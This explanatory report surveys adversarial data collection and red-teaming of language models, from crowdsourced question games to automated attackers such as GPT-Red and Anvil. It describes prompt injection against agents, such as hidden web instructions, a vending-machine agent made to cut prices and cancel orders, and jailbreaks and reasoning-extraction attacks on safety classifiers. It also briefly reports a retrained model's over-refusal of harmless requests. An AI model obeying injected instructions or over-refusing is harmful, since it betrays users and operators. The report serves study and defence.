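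The researchers changed the game as they went along, and the players responded.

- When players could see a chart of how often they had beaten the model, their success rate rose from 26.8% in the ten days before the change to 35% in the ten days after.
- When the game told players about rejected questions and took away 3 points for each, checkers agreed with the players' answers more often, by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions got easier. The accuracy of one large model that wasn't in the game rose from 66% to almost 70%.
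- The researchers retrained the opponent five times, partly to stop players from repeating a trick. Over that period the same large model's accuracy fell from 74% to 66%.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the game or its players may have contributed. The second result still makes sense, because a player who loses points whenever the checkers are confused will avoid anything that might confuse them, including some good hard questions.

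Players also found loopholes. Some could look up an obscure fact online and ask whether it was true ("Lobsters taste with their feet"), which tests memory more than common sense. Talmor and colleagues searched the web for every question and removed 421 that closely matched a search result. Players could also falsely mark the model's answer as wrong, with a penalty of 2 points if the checkers disagreed. Unless the game also took back the original points, this was a poor deterrent, because by the published rules a false win with both phrases would still leave 11 points, compared with 3 for an honest loss.

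The game cost an average of $0.17 per question, about half as much as an earlier version of the dataset. That average seems to cover every question written, not just those kept, since a single win could pay 19 cents. Players wrote 144,682 questions and the researchers kept 14,343, so each question in the finished dataset cost about $1.70.

In Yang and colleagues' tournament, a dragon-training game, workers competed for a bonus that went to those whose examples trained the best models. Workers with no limit on how many examples they could write wrote 30% more than those limited to ten. Cheating was difficult because the game put workers into random groups of 30 with no way to contact each other. Two friends in the same group could have written examples to suit each other's models, but each would have affected only a small part of the other's score. But the organisers have to train a separate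 model for every worker in every round, which is much harder with a large language model than with the small models of 2017.

Other games reduce the incentive to study one model's quirks. In *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game about associations between words and pictures, players get only one chance to trick the model. This makes the data less dependent on that model, but players also learn less about its weaknesses. In *Fool Me Twice* (2021), players fool each other. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that people try to cheat less when they enjoy a game. Talmor and colleagues' players also liked their game, but the researchers still needed the web search.

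### What experts can do with 100 questions

In 2022, a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection ran a contest that shows what skilled people can achieve without being paid by the question. In DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions against a fixed question-answering model, and the team with the highest share of validated model errors won. Teams could practise against the model as much as they liked beforehand. The organisers banned questions about the structure of a passage ("What is the third word?"). They also required successful questions on the same passage to have different answers, so that a team couldn't score repeatedly with one trick question.

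The winners were researchers and students at the University of Texas at Austin, mostly in linguistics and computer science. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) reports an error rate of 62%, which the organisers had not yet validated. The team began by listing features that might cause trouble, such as negation and numerical reasoning, and tried each one on a small sample.

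They also asked the model nonsense questions to see how it guessed. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, a colonizer of Texas, and asked who had won a Golden Globe in 1997, the model confidently chose Austin. It had apparently learned to pick a prominent name whenever a question began with "who".

The team used such habits to steer the model towards wrong answers. One passage describes wide dust belts around stars, with a radius of more than 50 astronomical units, and narrow ones, with a radius of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. Its radius makes it a wide belt, but the wording resembles the description of narrow belts, and the model answered "narrow".

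Kovatchev and colleagues spent 5 to 10 minutes on each passage and skipped some that looked unpromising. Skipping makes people more productive, but it raises the model's error rate because the model is never tested on the passages that look easiest for it. A team that skips freely can't be compared with crowd workers who have to write about whatever passage they get.

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) gives a closer record of its team's time. Three people with postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing wrote the 100 questions, sometimes alone and sometimes together. The last column counts everyone's time, so two people working together for 23 minutes count as 46 minutes.

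| People in the session | Questions | Fooled the model | Working time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 26 minutes |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46 minutes |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 74 minutes |

Pairs succeeded a little more often than individuals (51% against 43%) but took nearly twice the labour. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups wrote better attacks. Both could be true, since a contest with only 100 questions rewards a higher success rate however long the writing takes. For a large dataset, people working alone would probably produce more. However, the team didn't assign sessions at random, and the numbers are small.

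The experts' 26 minutes would cost about $6.40 at $15 an hour, and experts usually charge more. That is much more than the $0.58 to $0.70 in Kaushik and colleagues' trial, but the experts faced a stronger model, and the 26 minutes include all their failed attempts.

Practice seems to have helped people working alone, whose success rate rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. Pairs succeeded around 60% of the time throughout. The three people's predictions of which questions would fool the model agreed only weakly or moderately, so even experts with the same goal had different ideas about its weaknesses. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend a trial run, a written list of tactics that work, and annotators who know the subject.

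They also found that the software undercounted their successes. It used the same 40% word-overlap rule as *Beat the AI*. When they asked what a film producer was working on, the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model gave only the title of the first film. That is wrong, but it has an F1 of 80%, so the software counted it as a win for the model. The team found ten such cases and two errors in the other direction. By its own count, 55 of the 100 questions fooled the model, while the software had counted 47. (The 45 successes in the table are those on which the team and the software agreed.)

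Many of the successful questions were also strange. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and goes on for another 17 words. Romero Diaz and colleagues doubt that such questions help with real uses, and suggest scoring questions for how natural they are. A high fooling rate can therefore be a poor measure of an adversary's value, particularly when the only weaknesses left are ones ordinary users will never encounter.

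### Can developers train ordinary workers?

Experts are scarce, so Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested ways to get harder questions from crowd workers by randomly assigning them to four methods of writing multiple-choice questions. The workers had no model to attack, so the trial is about skill and feedback, not adversarial collection itself.

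One group only wrote questions, and a second also had to explain each one. The other two groups took a tutorial and did three practice rounds, with feedback after each, and only the better workers continued. Experts graded the work in one of these groups, and promoted crowd workers did most of the grading in the other.

The last two columns show how many percentage points each of two models scored below people, counting only questions on which all the human checkers agreed. A larger gap means a harder set of questions.

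| Method | Cost per question | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Writing and explaining | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Feedback from crowd workers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Feedback from other crowd workers cost more and gave mixed results, probably because the graders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the experts.

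Asking for explanations didn't help. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were uninformative, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Nie and colleagues also asked for explanations, but only after an annotator had fooled the model and so had a particular error to explain.

Only 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the last round, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the best writers rather than from teaching, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Those writers can be a small group. In Talmor and colleagues' game, 2,537 people played, but 55 of them wrote more than 85% of the final questions. Contributions to Anthropic's red-teaming data were similarly uneven.

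Expert feedback is expensive mostly because of the fixed cost of training workers, so it adds much less per question to a large dataset than to a small test set. Training cost about $120 for each worker who qualified, and after that the cost of a question went back to $1.75. Over about 1,580 questions, the extra $2.01 per question came to roughly $3,200. If the same workers had written 10,000 questions, the average would have fallen to about $2.07, or about $2.14 including the experts' own time, which averaged half an hour per worker in each round.

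But harder questions weren't clearly better for training. When Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each of the four sets and tested it on the other three, no set had a clear advantage. They point out that the sets may have been too small to show one.

### Prize contests and bounties

Developers can also pay outsiders for results. On 20 October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public red-teaming site with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In the main challenge, contestants try to get an AI agent to follow instructions hidden in a web page or forum post (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

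A prize fund limits what the sponsors spend, however many hours people put in. The contestants bear the risk, and most of them will win little or nothing. If all of the roughly 15,000 members of the site's online community competed, they would win an average of $20 each.

The work has also become more demanding. In the site's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes, and clever ones could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now means setting up a test environment and planting material for the agent to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this, and that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it. The new site offers beginners' challenges and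 training certificates, and invites top performers to join real testing projects. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each flaw that a developer accepts, usually only to the first person who reports it. This gives attackers a reason to look for new flaws, as did the rule in the original security contest that breakers who found the same bug had to share the points. Bounties work less well when nobody can quickly tell whether a report is valid.

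*Humanity's Last Exam* shows how that can go wrong, although its contributors were writing a test, not reporting flaws. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong. According to Scale AI, which helped to run the project, 13,000 questions went to expert reviewers and 3,000 were in the first public version. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by the research company FutureHouse, which found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in those subjects. The organisers later checked and put the figure at about 18%. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. When contributors can get a question accepted only by beating a model, quick checks let through many questions that the model fails because the listed answer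 is wrong.

### The strain on the people involved

Adversarial work is tiring even when the content is harmless. Romero Diaz and colleagues say that long group sessions with few successes wore them down until they sometimes submitted questions without fully discussing them. They still found working in pairs more enjoyable, and suggest it may reduce the risk of burnout. If so, pairs could be worth the extra labour cost on a long project.

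Red-teaming adds a different kind of strain, because people have to write and read abuse, threats or descriptions of violence. Reviewers also have to read each successful attack to check its label.

Pay and task design affect how distressing the work is. A bonus for each success rewards people for continuing with upsetting material, while hourly pay lets them take a break without losing a bonus. Workers who choose their own topics, as Anthropic's did, can avoid subjects they find distressing. This also leaves gaps in the data, so developers may need to recruit people who are willing to cover the missing subjects and give them shorter shifts. Both measures raise the cost of an attack, and the published costs per example don't show whether a project paid for them.

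## Can models assist or replace the human adversary?

Writing attacks is slow, expensive and sometimes upsetting, so researchers have increasingly given the work to models. The first models used this way only suggested questions for people to edit. Later systems learned from attacks that people had written. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported automated attackers that beat human red-teamers in the companies' own comparisons.

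### Suggestions that people can edit

In the smaller of the two randomised trials of adversarial questions, Bartolo and colleagues also tested a writing assistant. A worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and a language model suggested a question for it. The worker could accept the question, edit it or ask for another. The assistant wrote whole questions, whereas Redwood Research's editing tool offered replacements for single words.

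The trial had twenty versions of the task, each producing 2,000 checked training questions. Workers had a model to fool in some versions but not in others. The assistant was trained on SQuAD, on the adversarial questions in *Beat the AI*, or on both. The first suggestion the software showed was either the most likely question, the one on which the question-answering model did worst, or the one for which its answer was least certain.

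The table compares the two versions that had no assistant to three in which workers had an assistant trained on SQuAD but no model to attack. The last column gives the average F1 on the twelve MRQA datasets after training on each set.

| Model to attack? | Suggestions | Median time per question | Verified fooling rate | Time per fooling question | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 57 s | 0.63% | 192 min | 52.0 |
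| Yes | None | 62 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 58.8 |
| No | Likeliest | 38 s | 0.62% | 145 min | 53.6 |
| No | Model did worst | 56 s | 4.02% | 29 min | 54.3 |
| No | Model least sure | 63 s | 2.77% | 50 min | 53.2 |

Showing workers the likeliest questions cut the time they needed by about a third but didn't make the questions any harder. Showing them the questions that the model did worst on saved almost no time, but raised the fooling rate more than sixfold. Workers who saw these harder questions fooled the model more than twice as often as unaided workers who were trying to fool it, even though the aided workers never saw the model's answers.

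The questions that workers wrote with the assistant were still 4.5 points worse as training data than the adversarial questions written without it. The assistant had seen only SQuAD, so its suggestions probably kept workers close to the kinds of question already in SQuAD. These results don't support Bartolo and colleagues' treatment of a higher fooling rate as a sign of better training data.

Across all twenty versions of the task, one study reports that assistants sped up the work by over 30% and raised fooling rates more than fivefold. It also reports that training on assisted questions improved F1 by up to 6.1 points over training on unaided adversarial questions, but none of the assisted versions in the table shows a gain close to 6.1 points. In some versions, workers had both a model to attack and an assistant trained on earlier adversarial questions. The assistant may therefore be most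 useful after people have already written many adversarial questions without one.

### Multiplying human questions

The model that workers had to fool in this trial was unusually strong, partly because of synthetic data. In an earlier project, published in 2021, Bartolo and colleagues trained a generator on the human-written questions from *Beat the AI*. They used it to write 314,811 new questions about SQuAD's passages, about ten times the 30,000 that people had written for training. The software picked likely answers in each passage, wrote a question for each, and removed or relabelled doubtful pairs.

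Adding these questions to the training data raised the best F1 on the *Beat the AI* tests by 3.7 points. It also improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, so the gains weren't limited to adversarial tests.

The researchers then asked new crowd workers to try to fool the finished models. The workers succeeded 17.6% of the time against a model trained without the synthetic questions and 8.8% of the time against one trained with them. The synthetic questions therefore helped against new human attackers as well as on fixed tests.

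The rate had fallen to 1.86% by the time of the assistant trial. Bartolo and colleagues attribute this drop, which more synthetic data doesn't explain, mainly to a stronger language model (ELECTRA instead of RoBERTa) and stricter checks on the questions.

They also describe two limits of using a generator to multiply examples. Without further human input, a generator can only vary what it has learned, which "inevitably limits example diversity", and there is no guarantee that its questions will still be useful against a later, more capable model. They therefore put a person back into the process to work with the assistant.

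### Imitating attacks to prepare for later ones

A generator trained on old attacks is most useful if it also prepares a model for attacks that nobody has written yet. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using existing datasets collected in rounds. They trained a BERT classifier on the human attacks from round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*, with or without generated imitations, and tested it on rounds 2 and 3, which stood in for future attacks.

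They tried two kinds of generator. The first learned to write a hypothesis from a passage and a label, using the round 1 attacks as its examples. The second did the same, but with a small classifier that steered each word towards the intended label, because hard examples are easy to mislabel. One of its outputs combined two human sentences, about the population of Nassau County and a resort called Crystal Mountain, into "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." The generators were no larger or more capable than the classifier they were helping to train, so the gains can't come from a better model's knowledge.

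| Test | Round 1 human attacks | Plus imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| Round 2 | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| Round 3 | 29.4% | 40.2% |

On hate speech, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on current attacks but only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a later round. Imitation worked with as few as 500 human-written examples.

Older automatic attacks, which swap words or fill in templates, didn't reliably help, and methods that learned nothing from human attacks made the classifier less robust. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers make much larger edits and learn from each other's successes. They also found that the usual measures of an attack generator (its fooling rate, the accuracy of its labels and its resemblance to past attacks) didn't predict whether it would help against later attacks.

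The gains on *Adversarial NLI* are surprisingly large. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, BERT started from almost the same scores, and adding the real round 2 attacks brought its scores to 45.2% on round 2 and 33.4% on round 3. Imitations of the round 1 attacks, which required no new human-written examples, did nearly as well on round 2 and better on round 3.

One possible explanation is that BERT learned the annotators' habits of phrasing from the imitations, more than it learned to interpret text. Nie and colleagues' hypothesis-only results suggest that annotators in every round shared some of these habits, and a generator that imitates annotators will copy them.

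The test also included no new attacks on the new classifiers. It used rounds 2 and 3, which people had written to fool other models years earlier. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result shows that old attacks became less effective, but people facing the improved model might have found new ones, as Dinan and colleagues' workers did when the task changed.

### Removing the human writer

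Kazoom and colleagues use no human writers or checkers in their work on language inference. Their software sorts the target model's failures into groups, such as errors with negation or numbers, and learns which groups are worth training on. It receives a reward when the retrained model improves, minus penalties if the model forgets old skills and for using more data. Yang and colleagues' dragon-training game rewarded its workers similarly.

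With this method, a small RoBERTa model's accuracy on *Adversarial NLI* rose from 75.04% to 80.95%. The starting score is hard to reconcile with earlier work, since Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa scored only 53.7% on the full test after training on all three rounds. Kazoom and colleagues also used fixed benchmarks for their evaluations, so the results don't show whether new people would find the retrained model harder to fool.

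Attacks on chatbots and agents have been harder to automate. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. Paid annotators also tend to repeat known strategies, but a person who gets bored or stuck can try something different.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this with *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models train at the same time. The attacker writes prompt injections and earns a reward when a defender follows the hidden instruction. The defenders earn a reward for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones, as human annotators do in dynamic collection.

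Self-play also needs a reliable way to decide who won. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success, such as sending a private file to an outside address. Software can often check an action like that, whereas two or three people had to judge whether a sentence contradicted a passage. Self-play should be harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as harm, and in some red-teaming projects raters disagreed about this roughly a third of the time or more.

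OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of an existing prompt-injection contest. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though an attacker with more tries will succeed in more scenarios and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the time each side had.

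GPT-Red also succeeded against a deployed AI agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### What training against GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the finished version to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One family of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in over-refusal.

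GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The figure therefore measures only robustness to a familiar attacker, the same limitation as in Redwood Research's experiment. Repeating the contest with people attacking GPT-5.6 would be more informative, because they might try things that GPT-Red never does. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

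### Anthropic's comparison with a bug bounty

Anthropic has a more detailed comparison of models with people. In February 2026 it set a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 2027, which its *Previous goals* lists as completed on 6 October 2026. It built a system called Anvil, which *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes as using Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards.

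The main test used eight questions about biological weapons from Anthropic's bug bounties, which ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic ran Anvil on the same questions against three generations of its safety classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. According to Anthropic, Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

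The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports more of Anthropic's findings in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

Comparing days with weeks exaggerates the difference, because Anvil runs many sessions at once and people have other things to do. The number of requests is a fairer measure, and Anvil also found more severe jailbreaks with the same number of requests. But Anvil has a tool for probing the classifier's scores. If the bounty participants couldn't see those scores, some of Anvil's advantage came from better information.

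A second comparison concerned leaks of a model's hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and human experts found theirs after about 102,200. The worst leaks that each side found were about equally serious. The experts sent about one request per second for more than 27 hours, so they were almost certainly using software. The comparison is therefore between automation directed by a person and automation directed by Claude.

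The result of the third comparison depends on what counts as a success. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, and reported beating 11. Anthropic accepted only two, because its rule excluded attacks that used a less protected model for part of the work, as the other nine had. Anvil beat all 24 under that rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could combine models too.

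### A fixed test and a live attacker disagree

Anthropic also used Anvil to test successive versions of the safeguard against reasoning leaks. 智东西 gives results for three kinds of test:

- **Replaying old attacks:** the share that got past the safeguard fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.
- **Letting Anvil adapt:** the number of requests needed before half of its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.
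- **Real traffic:** the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5, and from 33.8% to 0% for Fable 5.1.

In the adaptive test, an attacker who can change tactics still gets through, but with roughly three times as much effort. The replayed attacks alone make the problem look almost solved. Results from real traffic suggest that the extra effort matters in practice, but Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole drop.

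People could also misuse effective automated attackers. Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. However, when Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of its sessions, usually at the first request. These safeguards offer some protection against outsiders copying the system with a public version of Claude, but none against someone with a capable model that has no safeguards.

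Models can automate the repair as well as the attack. Skye and Eam gave GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours to retrain a small Gemma model whose safety training had been removed. On held-out questions, the number of judgments that found harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1. But the repaired model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, up from none, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. GPT-6.1 Sol had met that limit on the questions it could practise on. An automated process can therefore fail to catch over-refusal, much as happened in Anthropic's early work with human red-teamers.

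### What people still find

Despite its higher scores, Anvil missed some of the strategies that the bounty participants found. Anthropic took samples of both sides' attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds of strategy. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6, so a collection that relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the known strategies.

Most of the strategies that only people used were weaker. Their median score was 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used, and Anvil also did better on 21 of the 30 that both used. Anvil therefore seems better for finding the worst current failure. Variety matters more for training data, because attackers can improve a weak strategy. People may also have contributed to the shared strategies, since researchers can give Anvil some to start with.

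A controlled experiment shows that human and model attackers can be quite different. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that labels written accounts as true or invented. Crowd workers and Llama 3.3, an open language model, rewrote accounts to reverse the label without changing the meaning. Each had up to ten tries and received the classifier's confidence after every one.

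| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true account look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make an invented account look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

People were equally good at making a text look truthful and making it look deceptive, but the language model was far better at the first and almost useless at the second. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of the wording suggests this is because people added specific signs of lying when the task called for them, while the model made much the same general changes each time, which happen to make a text look truthful.

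People and the model were each better at a different task, although their average success rates across the two tasks were similar, at about 52% for people and 47% for the model. Giving each task to the better attacker would raise the average to about 71%. A developer who trained the classifier only on the model's successful attacks would have almost no examples of true accounts that look false, so the classifier would probably still misjudge them.

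Llama 3.3 was released in 2024 and had no training for this task, so a newer model might do better. The crowd workers also weren't experts. The result is good evidence that people and models can have different blind spots, but not that this particular blind spot will last.

People's edits also strayed further from the original meaning than the model's. Pfründer and colleagues had other people rate the rewritten accounts, and excluded 70 of the 293 human ones for fitting the original story poorly. They excluded none of the model's for that reason. They also summarise a 2021 study by Mozes and colleagues that found the opposite with older algorithms. In that study, people and algorithms replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier. Many of the algorithms' edits changed the meaning or broke the grammar, while fewer of the human ones did. Among valid attacks, the two were about equally effective,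 but people needed fewer tries.

### Defences that had passed automated tests

People have also broken defences that looked strong in automated tests. In one such test, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system protected this way. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 exchanges, and that four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. Most participants failed, so the defence made attacks harder, but the automated test couldn't show that a few persistent people would pass every level.

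In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in defences from other research groups. Attackers, including human contestants, adapted to each defence and got past systems that had done well in their designers' own tests. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government red-teamers have found weaknesses in its later classifiers both before and after release.

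These examples mostly show that a weak automated test is a poor substitute for a determined attacker, human or automated. Many of the older tests replayed fixed prompts or used software that couldn't change its approach. GPT-Red and Anvil can change theirs, so a defence that survives them has passed a much harder test than those earlier systems did.

Human attackers don't always succeed, either. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. These were only the attacks that this group thought of, by email, against one assistant, so they don't justify the estimate that the rule of three would give for a random sample of all possible attacks, which is a success rate below 1 in 2,000.
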